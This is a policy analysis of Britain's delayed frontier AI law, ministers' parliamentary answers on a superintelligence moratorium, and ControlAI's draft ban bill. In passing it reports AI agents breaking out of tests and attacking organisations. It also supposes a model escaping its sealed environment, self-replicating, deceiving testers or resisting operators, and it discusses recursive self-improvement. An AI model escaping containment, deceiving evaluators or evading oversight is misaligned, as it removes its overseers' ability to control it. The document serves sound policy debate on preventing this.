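Many people blamed Washington for the delay. In early 2025 anonymous Labour sources told the press that ministers were holding the bill back until at least the summer to please the Trump administration. Onwurah said her committee had asked Vallance whether the delay was a response to JD Vance's and Elon Musk's criticism of European regulation (Jackson, 2025, *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill*). The timing fits this explanation, since the government promised a consultation "shortly" in the month Trump returned to office and by February would not give a date. When an MP asked Vallance whether Trump's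 repeal of President Biden's order on AI had affected the drafting, he replied that there was no bill for it to affect. The department said only that it was still refining its proposals.

American pressure cannot explain why the bill was missing in July 2024, when Biden was still president. It is also a weaker explanation for June 2026, when Trump had just set up a framework for the American government to review new frontier models before release. Alexander told the Lords that the United States had made such testing compulsory, but the framework was voluntary. A British testing law would still have been closer to American policy than before, though the administration might have objected to another country imposing one on American companies.

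The copyright dispute better explains the second year of delay. Creative industries were fighting the government over whether AI companies could train on their work without permission, and in June 2025 Kyle tied the frontier law to that dispute. The minister who answered peers in July 2026 conceded that the government's earlier copyright proposals had won over neither the creative industries nor the technology companies. She said ministers had set out a new plan in March and would take it forward over the summer and beyond. A bill meant to settle both copyright and safety could hardly have been ready for the King's Speech in May. But the government caused this delay itself, because Kyle could have kept to the narrow bill he had promised.

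Ministers also worried about investment. Vallance warned in February 2025 that over-regulating a fast-moving technology would kill it, and said in April that the proposals had to "incentivise investment and innovation". They offered little evidence that this law would drive anyone away. Lord Black of Brentwood, a Conservative who chairs the News Media Association, offered a counterexample in the June debate. Google had announced the day before that publishers would have more control over its use of their work, after Britain's competition regulator imposed rules on search. He concluded that big technology companies would not flee proportionate regulation. However, Google has an enormous search business to protect in Britain, and a company would lose much less by withholding a new model from the country.

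Lloyd's explanation, the preference for regulation at the point of use, is the weakest. Vallance stated the same preference in a written answer of June 2025, but applied it to the "vast majority" of AI systems. In his committee evidence that February, he had defended it alongside a separate law for frontier models. The two were compatible, so the preference alone cannot explain why ministers dropped the law.

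The most likely explanation for the two years of delay is that the text was not ready in 2024, Trump's return made ministers hesitate early in 2025, and the copyright dispute then held the bill up until Starmer's government had lost interest. The evidence that Trump's return had this effect is mainly its timing and unnamed sources.

### From Burnham's arrival to December 2026

Burnham inherited the pledge with the manifesto. In August, Ritchie urged him to carry it out in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*. Ritchie accepted that the 2024 case for the law had relied heavily on what AI might one day be able to do, but argued that AI now had those abilities. Two years earlier, the best systems could just about search the web by themselves, but by that August, AI agents had broken out of their tests and attacked real organisations.

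At Labour's conference in the autumn, a few weeks after Sobel presented his bill to ban superintelligence, Narayan said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". His reasons, as Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, were that Britain lacked the power and data centres to build superintelligence and that its copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there.

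John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, told Breese that Narayan was "overstating the position". A developer can lawfully train on its own or licensed material, and one that copies without permission mainly risks being sued by the copyright owners. Even if Narayan were right about copyright, the 2024 pledge would still matter, because the leading developers already train their models abroad and the planned law was supposed to give the government information about those models and a firm right to test them.

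Later in October, the government asked Parliament for similar powers through a new clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. Harbottle & Lewis had guessed in July 2024 that ministers might use that bill to regulate frontier developers. If the clause becomes law, the government will have much of what Kyle wanted without a separate AI bill. A Commons committee argued in November for going further and creating a regulator.

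Ministers have moved further from a dedicated law. On 2 December Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that the government would seek common safeguards through its G20 presidency before introducing a law. Five days later Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, told the BBC that a British AI law could cut the country off from the newest models. He said such a law was "not something any one country could pass" (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*).

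Vallance had said something similar in February 2025, when he called it "pretty pointless" for one country to end up with completely bespoke rules. At the time he was still promising a frontier law, and he expected countries to start with different rules and later align them. Reynolds used the same concern as a reason not to start legislating. His position is also hard to reconcile with the October clause, which would apply British powers to the companies he was afraid of losing. His fear has some basis, since most frontier developers are American and could leave Britain out of a launch. But Britain had already lost early access to Mythos 5.1 without passing any law, so waiting had not secured its access.

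## What ministers have told Parliament about banning superintelligence

If no single country can pass an AI law, as Reynolds argued, the obvious alternative is an international agreement. MPs and peers had been asking ministers about one since late 2025, often with superintelligence in mind. In the exchanges from December 2025 to September 2026, ministers neither accepted nor expressly rejected a ban or moratorium. They gave five main reasons for not accepting one, most of which support delay better than refusal.

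| Date | Question | Minister | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 December 2025 (written) | How will the government monitor and regulate superintelligence? | Narayan | Experts disagree; AISI is building the evidence |
| 10 December 2025 | Ben Lake: will Britain lead efforts towards a global prohibition? | Narayan | Regulation at the point of use; work with allies; no speculation about legislation |
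| 17 December 2025 (written) | What risks does superintelligence pose? | Baroness Lloyd | The same opening words as on 3 December |
| 8 January 2026 | Lord Fairfax: will Britain prevent development at home and seek an international ban? | Lord Leong | Governments need a shared scientific understanding first; regulation at the point of use |
| 26 January 2026 | Lord Hunt: will the government regulate development? | Baroness Lloyd | Disputed definition; regulation at the point of use; no speculation about legislation |
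| 29 January 2026 | Lord Hunt: will Britain propose an international moratorium? | Baroness Lloyd | Regulation at the point of use; AISI's testing; international work under way; no speculation about legislation |
| 3 February 2026 | Baroness Berger: when will superintelligence arrive, and with what effect? | Lord Leong | AISI is assessing the risks; legislation "where necessary" |
| 20 May 2026 | Iqbal Mohamed: will ministers introduce enforceable international standards? | Narayan | Regulation at the point of use; new powers over chatbots; AISI |
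| 28 September 2026 (written) | Lord Goldsmith: is Britain discussing international regulation with other governments? | Lord Wood | Regulation at the point of use; AISI's work with foreign counterparts |
| 19 November 2026 | Ben Lake: will Britain restrict development and use its G20 presidency to seek cooperation? | Not in press reports | Not in press reports |

### The first answers

In a written answer on 3 December, Narayan said there was "considerable debate and uncertainty" about artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, but that the possibility of their development "must be taken seriously". He said AISI would build the evidence on risks such as loss of control, and the government would take further steps "where required". He had been asked about "appropriate regulation" but did not name any. Two weeks later Baroness Lloyd opened an answer to a peer with the same sentences,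 so this was an agreed line.

On 10 December MPs debated AI safety in Westminster Hall, a secondary chamber where they cannot vote on the topic (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, opened the debate and asked for an AI bill. Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party, went further, citing a call by the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to prohibit superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that developers could build it safely. Lake said the prohibition had to be global. He wanted Britain to bring the United States and China to a new safety summit, because he thought the summits since Bletchley had put growth first.

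Victoria Collins, for the Liberal Democrats, proposed an AI safety agency that might have its headquarters in Britain. Ben Spencer, for the Conservatives, said it was naive at best to expect hostile states to observe international rules on AI development. According to the text published by Westminster Brief, a website that reproduces parliamentary records, Narayan replied in one sentence to both of them and to the speaker who wanted a worldwide ban. He said Britain was cooperating with its allies on security and research, and helping to "shape responsible norms for frontier AI". He did not give the government's view of a ban in that reply.

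In the House of Lords on 8 January, Lord Fairfax of Cameron cited a warning by the head of MI5 about AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control". Lord Fairfax, a Conservative who had help from ControlAI with his speech, asked ministers to recognise publicly that superintelligence threatened humanity with extinction, to prevent its development in Britain and to champion an international agreement prohibiting it.

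Lord Leong, replying for the government, did not take up any of these requests. According to Parallel Parliament (2026), he said that some experts expected artificial general intelligence by 2030 and that the government was preparing for possible rapid progress. But he argued that without a shared scientific understanding, governments risked "underreacting to threats or overcorrecting against innovation". He came closest to a refusal near the end, when he said that safety was "not about stopping progress" but about keeping human control over it. A supporter of a moratorium could agree that humans should keep control and argue that this requires pausing progress if control is falling behind.

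Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, interrupted to ask whether regulating use gave developers of general AI a "free pass". Leong replied that AI had several layers, including infrastructure, data and models, and asked, "At which level are we going to regulate?" He said the government was still working that out with "the community". Labour had already answered the question in its manifesto by promising binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models.

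Two weeks later, another peer asked how Britain was preparing for the risks described in *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast of very fast AI progress. Leong again pointed to AISI (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

On 26 January Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, asked what plans the government had to regulate the development of superintelligent AI. Baroness Lloyd said people were still debating how to define superintelligence "and whether it is achievable". Baroness Harding of Winscombe, a Conservative, suggested that ministers appoint a commission on the ethics of superintelligence, because she worried that AISI studied what AI does rather than what it should do. Lloyd replied that AISI already worked with other institutes on some of the implications for society, but did not say whether she would consider a commission.

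### The Lords debate on an international moratorium

Three days later, Hunt asked what plans ministers had to propose an international moratorium on developing superintelligent AI. He wanted development to proceed only if it was safe and controllable.

Hunt began by quoting AISI's warning that unintended behaviour could, in the worst case, lead to "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control". He argued that companies would not hold back on their own, because each felt compelled to move faster than its competitors. But governments could agree to stop them, he said, because it was not in the interest of the United States, China or Britain to lose control of their military systems. He added that countries had made treaties in equally difficult times, on nuclear weapons in the 1980s and chemical weapons in the 1990s. Hunt also said that Demis Hassabis had told the Davos meeting the week before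 that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries did the same.

Hunt thought Britain was well placed to lead because it had regulated another technology in advance, an example he borrowed from Harding. In the 1980s, a committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed a 14-day limit on experiments on human embryos, at a time when scientists could keep embryos alive for only two days. The rule lasted for decades and, Hunt said, helped set a standard for other countries.

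Warnock's 14-day limit on embryo research is a good precedent for acting early but a poor one for enforcement. Superintelligence has no agreed unit of measurement and armies would want it, whereas days are easy to count and no army wanted older embryos. The chemical weapons treaty is a closer precedent because it bans something armies want, but inspectors who find a stockpile of nerve gas know its purpose, while a data centre can use the same chips to train a forbidden model or a permitted one.

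Clement-Jones also cited the 1987 Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer as a precedent, and said that every country had signed it within two years. It came into force within two years, but it took until 2009 for every country to ratify it. It still shows that a treaty can start with some countries and add others later, though that would be riskier for superintelligence if a country outside the treaty could build it first.

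Ten members of the Lords spoke before the minister and split about evenly (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat, called a moratorium and binding international regulation "our only hope", though he expected it to be hard to agree and harder to enforce. The Bishop of Hereford wanted a moratorium until developers could give machines something like human wisdom and could shut them down safely. Baroness Foster of Aghadrumsee, a former first minister of Northern Ireland, specified "verifiable commitments from all major AI-developing nations" and suggested starting the conversation in the Commonwealth.

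Lord Tarassenko, the sceptic with the most technical knowledge, used a five-level scale from Google DeepMind whose highest level, superintelligence, means outperforming all humans. He said some narrow systems, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, were already superhuman on that scale, but general AI was still at the first level. After talking to colleagues at AISI and the Alan Turing Institute, he had concluded that a moratorium "would be unenforceable".

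He did not explain why, and peers had already heard a partial reply on 8 January. Lord Goldsmith of Richmond Park, a Conservative, had pointed out that the most advanced AI depends on chips made with a scarce supply of specialised machines and installed in massive data centres. Governments could monitor these choke points, so inspectors could plausibly find a very large training run. It would be harder for them to know whether the run would produce superintelligence, as they would need to do to enforce a moratorium on it. Tarassenko's objection is therefore stronger against Hunt's proposal than against a compute cap, which inspectors could check by counting chips and hours.

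Tarassenko was open to some limits. He asked for a consultation on regulating general AI, which should consider legally requiring companies to give AISI access to their models.

Lord Markham, for the Conservatives, accepted that the danger was serious but feared that North Korea or al-Qaeda might develop superintelligence while the West held back. He argued that nuclear weapons had spread to North Korea even though they need enriched uranium and large, visible facilities, and that superintelligence would take fewer resources and be easier to hide. He thought the winner would probably take all, so he worried more about a "one-sided moratorium" than about the technology. He preferred heavy spending on checking models and research into kill switches, which Britain could then offer to the world.

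Markham mostly argued against a one-sided moratorium, but Hunt had asked for an international one. Markham could fairly answer that an international moratorium becomes one-sided if somebody cheats, though the groups he named were poor examples of potential cheats. Frontier models cost far more than al-Qaeda could spend, and the chips come from few suppliers. A more realistic worry is that a rich state would cheat in secret, and this risk grows as improved methods reduce the computing power a dangerous model needs. Markham's winner-takes-all premise also assumes that the winner can control what it has built, which Hunt had given reasons to doubt.

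Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative, thought a moratorium was highly desirable but impossible in the short term, because the United States would not regulate AI development while President Trump was in office and would probably obstruct anyone who tried. She wanted Britain to require researchers and companies to report what they were doing. Lord Patel, an independent peer, said moratoriums would not work and preferred measured regulation alongside countries such as South Korea and Australia.

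Hunt had asked whether ministers would seek a moratorium. Lord Stevenson of Balmacara, a fellow Labour peer, instead asked Lloyd to confirm that the government had "no plan to suppress the development" of superintelligence. A clear answer to either question would have settled the government's position.

Lloyd gave neither, and did not use the words "moratorium" or "superintelligence" in her reply. She said AI had to remain "secure and controllable" and that regulators were already acting. The data protection regulator, for instance, had published guidance, and the financial regulator was reviewing how AI might transform its sector. AISI had tested more than 30 models with the laboratories, she said, and "we think this is the best way to proceed". It was also tracking abilities that might help AI evade human control, and supporting a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI reliable and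 in line with human values. Abroad, Britain coordinated a network of ten members that develops ways to evaluate AI, and had helped shape initiatives at the United Nations and the Council of Europe.

She added that the government was "prepared to step up" and take further action, but could not speculate about legislation. She also argued that leading in AI would keep Britain "safest of all".

Lloyd's reply leans against a moratorium but does not rule one out. She considers voluntary testing the best way to proceed and safety a result of being competitive, so she is unlikely to be drafting a treaty to stop development. But she did not adopt Tarassenko's view that a moratorium would be unenforceable, or Markham's that rivals would carry on, although either would have given her an easy reason to reject one.

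### From February to November

According to Parallel Parliament, Baroness Berger's question on 3 February was about timing and impact. The follow-up questions went further, and the most detailed exchange was about the Council of Europe's convention on AI, a treaty that would require Britain to keep AI compatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Lloyd had praised the convention the week before, so Clement-Jones asked when Britain would ratify it. Leong listed the international bodies Britain worked with but gave no date.

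Another peer asked for a commission of experts on superintelligence. Leong answered that AISI tested frontier models against "clear red lines", such as whether a model could copy itself or deceive people, according to Westminster Brief. He also said it had conducted more than 30 such tests in the previous couple of months. Since October, ministers had given a similar figure for all the models AISI had ever tested, so he probably misremembered the period.

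On 20 May Iqbal Mohamed asked Narayan to move beyond non-binding agreements and introduce "enforceable, internationally agreed standards". Narayan pointed to existing rules that apply when AI is used, and to a new act that let ministers bring more chatbots under the law on illegal content. He said AISI had put Britain at the frontier of international thinking on policy, and that there were "some voluntary requirements on top", according to Westminster Brief. Rules on illegal content are enforceable but not international, and they concern what a chatbot shows its users. They would have no effect on a company training a more powerful model.

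Mansfield (2026), in *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*, announced Lake's next debate for the evening of 26 October, but it probably did not take place. That day's main business, a bill on unsafe cladding, ran until 7 p.m., according to UK Parliament's *Order Paper for Monday 26 October 2026* (2026), so Lake could have spoken only after that. Carmarthenshire News Online's *Ben Lake MP Spearheaded First Commons Debate on Regulating Advanced AI* (2026) reported that he led a debate on 19 November, and quoted him calling it the first ever on the subject in the Commons chamber. He is unlikely to have said that if he had led another there three weeks earlier.

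In November Lake wanted binding rules for the most powerful systems and restrictions on what he called "runaway machine intelligence". He also wanted Britain to use its G20 presidency to lead international cooperation (Davies, 2026, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*). Neither newspaper reported the minister's reply.

### How well the five reasons hold up

Lloyd had a point about definitions, because a company needs to know before it starts training whether a law applies to its model, and it can't tell that from the phrase "outperforms all human beings". Viscount Camrose, Sunak's former AI minister, had argued on 8 January that regulation would always lag behind the technology without an internationally accepted definition. But the government could have asked someone to work on one. Peers suggested an expert commission several times in January and February,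 and ministers responded each time by describing AISI.

Doubt about whether superintelligence is achievable is a weaker reason against a ban. If nobody can build it, a well-drafted ban would stop nothing and do little harm. A loosely worded ban could block useful systems, which is a reason to draft carefully. Meanwhile, Leong told the Lords that AI might exceed human capabilities by 2030. That would leave about four years for Parliament to settle a definition and for other countries to agree to it, so ministers had good reason to start early.

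Leong's fear of overcorrecting is a fair reason to gather evidence first, since a moratorium would delay real benefits, such as the new drugs that Patel hoped for. But ministers did not say what evidence would be enough. Leong's red lines, which included self-replication, came closest to a threshold. AISI had already reported a steep rise in models' success at simplified self-replication tasks, but Leong did not say whether that had crossed the line or what would happen if a model did. AISI has no power to make a company stop if its model crosses a red line.

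Evidence may also come too late. If the harm is an irreversible loss of control, there will be no decisive evidence until it has happened. Warnock's committee decided on a 14-day limit for keeping embryos alive before scientists had kept one alive that long.

The reason ministers relied on most was regulation at the point of use. Narayan said on 10 December that this was where the risk arose and where action was most feasible. This approach works when somebody is in charge of the system. For example, if a hospital's diagnostic software makes dangerous mistakes, the medicines regulator can act against the manufacturer and the hospital can switch the software off.

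In the moratorium debate, Clement-Jones objected that regulating AI's use sector by sector fails for superintelligence because "we will have lost the ability to control it at all." Rules about use work only if a person or company can obey them. If a system resists its operators, a regulator can fine them, but they cannot make the system comply. A system could also escape during testing, before it has any users to regulate.

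His conclusion follows only if a superintelligent system would escape control. If researchers learned to build one that reliably followed instructions, the main danger would be the people giving the instructions, so rules about its use would matter a great deal. But ministers could not assume that this research would succeed, since they were funding it because they thought control might fail. The objection also supports some control over development, but not necessarily a moratorium. A licence for large training runs or a conditional halt would also meet the objection, if the tests came early enough.

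The ministers' wording did not rule out such controls. They said that "most" AI, or "the vast majority", should be regulated at the point of use, and superintelligence is an obvious candidate for an exception. None said what rules would apply to the exceptions. In the December debate, Narayan endorsed a comparison by the Liberal Democrat MP Martin Wrigley, who had likened regulating AI as a technology to regulating the wheel instead of the car. But Wrigley was speaking about today's systems, and had called general AI "a whole new question".

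Almost all the international work ministers listed was about measuring AI or agreeing principles for its use, which does not show that Britain was discussing limits on development. The work has some value for a moratorium, because countries cannot enforce a limit unless they agree on how to test for it. But ministers never described it as preparation for one, and they did not mention China when they named members of the evaluation network. Britain had not ratified the convention they cited. Wingate (2026) reports in *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules amid safety fears* that in September the government had also not signed a declaration led by Finland that called for AI to remain under human control.

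The refusal to speculate about legislation is the least relevant of the five. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025) shows that ministers were already using it in November 2025, and it is an ordinary way to avoid announcing a bill before a King's Speech. Labour was more open in 2024, when Peter Kyle named the year in which he would legislate. More importantly, the refusal does not answer Hunt's question, because Britain could propose a moratorium to other governments at a summit without a bill or any commitment to legislate. Parliament could consider legislation if the talks succeeded.

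### What changed in the answers

Ministers became franker about the dangers of AI. In December 2025 Narayan wrote that more capable AI "may" worsen existing risks and bring new ones. In January Lloyd was still unsure that superintelligence was possible. By September ministers had real incidents to describe, and Narayan told Parliament that the ability to understand, secure and control these systems "must advance with them". That could be a reason to speed up the work on control or to slow down the development of the systems, but Narayan discussed only speeding up the work on control.

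Ministers' language about legislation also shifted. At first they declined to speculate. On 3 February Leong said the government would legislate "where necessary, but we will do so carefully", and by July the government's position was that it would do so "where we need to". That autumn Narayan told a Commons committee that ministers were considering "the full range of potential interventions". The later answers sound more open to action, but they contain no test for when it is necessary.

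Ministers' account of how Britain regulates AI barely changed. In September Lord Goldsmith asked what discussions the government was having with other countries about regulating superintelligent AI. Lord Wood of Anfield, answering for the Foreign Office on 28 September, said without the earlier hedging that AI's "rapidly advancing capabilities also bring serious risks". He then repeated the commitment to regulating most AI at the point of use, in almost the same words Lloyd had used in January under a different prime minister.

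Wood wrote about sharing information on models and about the evaluation network, which Britain now chaired, but did not identify any discussion with another government about regulation. Stan reported that the government had called Sobel's bill the wrong approach two weeks earlier. Wood did not repeat that objection or say whether it extended to an international agreement.

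## The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill and the government's refusal

In September 2026, ministers called the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill the wrong approach. Besides banning superintelligence, the published draft has rules on computing power, particular AI capabilities and the use of AI to do AI research. Some of these rules would affect training runs that fall well short of superintelligence. Ministers could object to one rule and accept the others, but they refused to support the bill as a whole.

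Alex Sobel, the Labour MP for Leeds Central and Headingley, introduced the bill on 8 September in a slot UK Parliament (2026) listed as "Artificial superintelligence". ControlAI had drafted it with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, according to the group's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. ControlAI published the bill the day before Sobel spoke, as MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) reported.

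An MP can introduce a ten-minute-rule bill with little more than a title and supply the text later, so ControlAI's draft is the best guide to what Sobel proposed. After his speech, Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* quoted a definition of superintelligence that matches the draft except that it has "capability" instead of "capabilities". The bill's other clauses may differ more. The draft also contains errors, such as a reference to the wrong subsection in the clause that sets fines for ignoring safety precautions.

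### Superintelligence as the power to defeat the state

Clause 3 of ControlAI's draft defines an AI system as superintelligent if it "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because it is able to overpower, evade or undermine the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. A system with this ability meets the definition even if it has never attacked anyone, and the definition does not compare its intelligence with that of humans.

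This partly answers Baroness Lloyd's point, made in the Lords in January, that people still disagreed about what superintelligence was. Officials regularly assess threats to national security, whereas no court has experience of judging whether a machine outperforms every human. The definition would also cover a system that was excellent at hacking and persuasion but poor at physics, which could still be dangerous.

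But the test depends on how much the authorities can withstand, so a cut to the cyber defence budget could make a lawful model count as superintelligent, and an upgrade to those defences could reverse that. It is also unclear whether a system must be able to defeat all four authorities or only one. If one is enough, an adaptive computer virus that could shut down police systems nationwide might qualify, although hardly anyone would call it superintelligent. Nobody can safely and directly test whether a system could defeat the army, so a prosecutor would have to argue from tests of narrower skills.

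The definition applies even to a system that obeys its owners perfectly, and the ban binds the Crown, so the armed forces could not build one either. Sobel's main argument to the Commons was that nobody "knows how to keep superintelligent AI under human control" and that such a system would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres". If researchers solved this problem, his argument would no longer apply, but the ban would continue because the draft has no expiry date and no condition for lifting it.

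Other supporters of a ban have asked for a conditional moratorium. The call by Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio that Ben Lake had cited in Parliament would prohibit superintelligence only until scientists agreed that it was safe. More than 800 other prominent figures signed it in 2025, and it also required the public's consent, as a guest commentary for RUSI notes. Sobel's bill could have included the same conditions, which would have made it harder to portray as hostile to the technology. But a permanent ban has the advantage that nobody has to decide when scientists agree, a decision companies would lobby hard to influence.

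### Registering compute and restricting skills

Because superintelligence is hard to test for directly, the draft would also regulate the inputs, skills and research that bring it closer, which it calls precursors. Most of the powers would go to the home secretary rather than the minister for AI.

Companies that supply large amounts of computing power in Britain would have to keep a register of who their customers were, how much computing power each one used and, if the supplier knew, what for. They would also have to send the government regular returns on their total capacity and largest customers, and report any customer they suspected of breaking the new law.

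None of this limits how much compute a company may use. If the imagined company from the start of this account booked 6 × 10²⁶ operations at a British data centre, the centre's owner would record the booking and officials could ask to see the record, but the size of the run would not make it unlawful. Inspectors would have to find out what the company was building, whereas under a compute cap they could just count operations. The advantage is that a company could still use huge amounts of compute to study proteins or the climate.

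The rules on skills are much stricter. The home secretary would have to list four:

- breaking into computer systems
- manipulating people into seriously harmful acts
- obtaining enough money to pay for staff, services or infrastructure
- designing, making or obtaining dangerous technology, such as biological weapons

A skill counts only if the system can use it without meaningful human direction. Developers would have to take precautions against any "material" improvement in these skills, meaning one that an expert would consider meaningful. They would have to filter their training data, avoid rewarding a model for such behaviour, and watch for harmless abilities that carry over into dangerous ones.

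That last precaution could broaden the rules' reach the most. A model that gets better at writing software usually gets better at attacking it, and one that can run a small business can presumably earn money. If models keep improving at the pace AISI has measured in cyber tasks, an ordinary new frontier model would probably show a material improvement in at least one listed skill. The draft does not make clear whether to compare a new model with the developer's previous one, with the best model on the market or with its own earlier state during training.

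ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* calls for "a surgical AI Bill". The ban itself may be surgical, but the precautions would affect almost any company that trained a frontier model in Britain. Before making the rules, the home secretary would have to publish the dangers they were meant to prevent and explain why they went no further than necessary, then review that explanation at least every six months. The burden on each developer would also have to be proportionate to the risk. Depending on the minister, the rules could still range from fairly light to strict enough to make frontier training in Britain impractical.

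### Intent, recklessness and the fines

The bill would make it a crime to develop superintelligence intentionally, to act with reckless disregard for the risk of developing it, or to deploy or operate it.

Intent could be hard to prove. Lord Clement-Jones told the Lords in January that superintelligence "is the explicit goal of major AI companies", as Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026) records, but he meant AI that surpasses human intelligence in every field. A company could openly pursue that and deny that it was trying to build something able to defeat the armed forces. The draft makes this defence harder by treating any activity designed to materially improve a listed skill as one that helps to develop superintelligence. A British security firm that trained an AI agent to break into networks, to find weaknesses before criminals did, could therefore commit the main offence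 without wanting anything like superintelligence, and could not defend itself by pointing to the benefits.

A developer would be reckless if there was a substantial risk that its work would lead to superintelligence, and it ignored that risk or went ahead when a reasonable person with the same expertise would have stopped. If the work led to a material improvement in a listed skill, the court would presume that the risk was substantial. If the developer had also broken the rules on precautions in a way that contributed to the risk, the court would treat it as reckless unless there was evidence to the contrary.

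The court would have to consider any extra precautions the developer had taken, except those meant to manage a superintelligent system once it existed. The draft's purpose is to prevent such systems from being built, so a strong sealed environment would be a poor defence against a charge of recklessness. By contrast, the promise companies made at Seoul allowed them to continue if their safeguards brought the remaining risk below their own threshold.

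An individual could go to prison for life. A company could face a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover in the previous business year, whichever was greater. If the offence continued, the court could add a daily fine of up to 5% of the company's average daily turnover.

| Worldwide turnover | 10% of turnover | Maximum fine | Maximum extra fine per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| £10 billion | £1 billion | £1 billion | About £1.4 million |
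| £180 million | £18 million | £18 million | About £25,000 |
| £50 million | £5 million | £18 million | About £6,800 |

The company with £50 million in turnover could lose 36% of its annual turnover, compared with 10% for the larger one. Yet a young AI company may have a small turnover and billions of pounds from investors, so £18 million might not deter it. Forfeiture would hurt it more, because after a conviction the court would have to confiscate the model, its training data and the hardware used to build it, and would normally have to order their destruction.

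Life imprisonment looks extreme for recklessness about a system that nobody has yet built. ControlAI presumably thinks punishment has to deter people beforehand because the harm could be irreversible. But severe penalties also discourage people from admitting mistakes, and regulators most need to hear about a dangerous surprise in the first few hours. To address this, the draft would require ministers to protect whistleblowers and people who report their own accidents. Ministers would have six months after the bill became law to set up these protections, but the main offences would take effect after three, so engineers who reported a dangerous ability in the intervening months could expose themselves to prosecution.

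### Automated AI research

The draft would also ban work aimed at getting AI systems to do a substantial part of AI research with "material autonomy". The activities covered include choosing research questions, designing and training models, creating training data, running whole projects and designing AI chips. The penalties would be the same as for developing superintelligence. The ban would take effect only once the home secretary had made regulations naming automated research as prohibited. The draft requires such regulations but sets no deadline.

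The worry behind this ban is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. If each generation arrived sooner than the last, regulators might have no time to react. By late November 2026, companies were already using AI to help build their next models, and this appeared to be speeding up their work, according to a letter from AISI to Andy Burnham. AISI considered it highly uncertain whether AI could ever build better models with no human involved. Burnham read from the letter at a hearing, and Byrne (2026) published the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

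Whether the laboratories' current work would be illegal depends on how they supervise it. A system has material autonomy only if it meets both of two conditions:

1. It decides or materially influences the aims, designs or methods of the research.
2. No person specified or approved these before each material stage.

Suppose the imagined company uses AI in three ways. In the first, an engineer designs a new training method and asks a model to write the code. This is lawful, because a person specified the method. In the second, a model proposes 50 experiments and the engineer approves the plan before anything runs. This is probably lawful too, even though the ideas came from the model. In the third, the engineer leaves AI agents working over a weekend. They run an experiment, study the result, change the method and start again without asking anyone. If the agents do a substantial part of the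 company's research this way, setting up the system is a crime.

AISI's letter does not show which of these is most common. Byrne told Burnham that some companies were beginning to use AI to improve AI "without humans in the loop". If he was right, those companies were doing what the draft would forbid, although most of them work mainly outside Britain.

The draft also does not define "material stage". If every change of method starts a new stage, researchers would have to interrupt their agents constantly and lose much of the benefit of using them. If a stage can last a month, one signature could cover thousands of decisions that no person has seen. Under the rules on dangerous skills, human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory" does not count, but the definition of autonomous research has no such wording. A company might therefore comply even if a manager approved every plan without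 reading it. This loophole would be easy to close, but if it remains, the ban might add a lot of paperwork without ensuring much supervision.

Researchers would have a more serious objection, because the ban does not distinguish dangerous work from safety work. It covers devising ways to evaluate AI systems. A university might be breaking the law if it had AI agents invent and run better tests for deception and revise the tests as they learned. So might a hospital research group whose software automatically searched for the best design of a tumour detector. A court could decide that such small projects were not a "substantial" use of AI in research, but a researcher facing a possible life sentence would not want to rely on that. The duty to keep burdens proportionate applies to the rules on skills, not to this ban.

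Sobel has answered the general complaint that a ban would harm research. He told the Commons that AI promised "vast benefits for science, medicine and the UK's prosperity" but that superintelligence was different because it would not be a tool. In LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), he had argued that a law should make pursuing superintelligence illegal and redirect companies away from it. This is a good answer for a hospital that wants to use a specialised AI system, but it does not help people who want to automate safety research. They might say that human researchers alone cannot keep up with automated development. An exemption for supervised safety work would address most of their complaint, but it would also give companies a reason to describe as much of their research as possible as safety work.

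### Inspectors, emergency orders and a treaty

The draft would give the state powers that AISI lacks. Inspectors could enter a company's premises, copy its records and test its models. They could stop the company from watching the tests or keeping the results, so that it could not train its next model to pass them. The home secretary could suspend an activity if they reasonably believed that somebody was likely to break the law and that continuing the activity could contribute to superintelligence. The draft sets no maximum length for a suspension.

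The home secretary could also issue a separate emergency direction, even if nobody had broken any rule. If the home secretary, rather than the developer, decided that a listed skill was approaching a level that posed a material risk to national security, they could order the developer to stop development for up to six months. They could renew the order after explaining the reasons to Parliament.

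A simple ban on superintelligence would have let the imagined company start its training run on 1 March. Under the draft, the company would first need to take precautions against improving the listed skills. Since it expected its model to beat every existing one, it might decide that the legal risk was too great and train abroad. If it went ahead and the model broke out of its sealed environment on day 60, a minister who learned of the breakout could stop the run at once. The draft therefore comes closer to pausing frontier training in Britain than a simple ban on superintelligence would.

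The government would also have to "seek to secure" a worldwide ban by treaty, with arrangements for inspection and enforcement. The treaty should let other countries join later and let its members pressure those that stayed out. Until then, ministers would have to hold or help hold an international meeting on superintelligence at least twice a year, report annually to Parliament on their efforts, and rehearse their emergency plans every six months.

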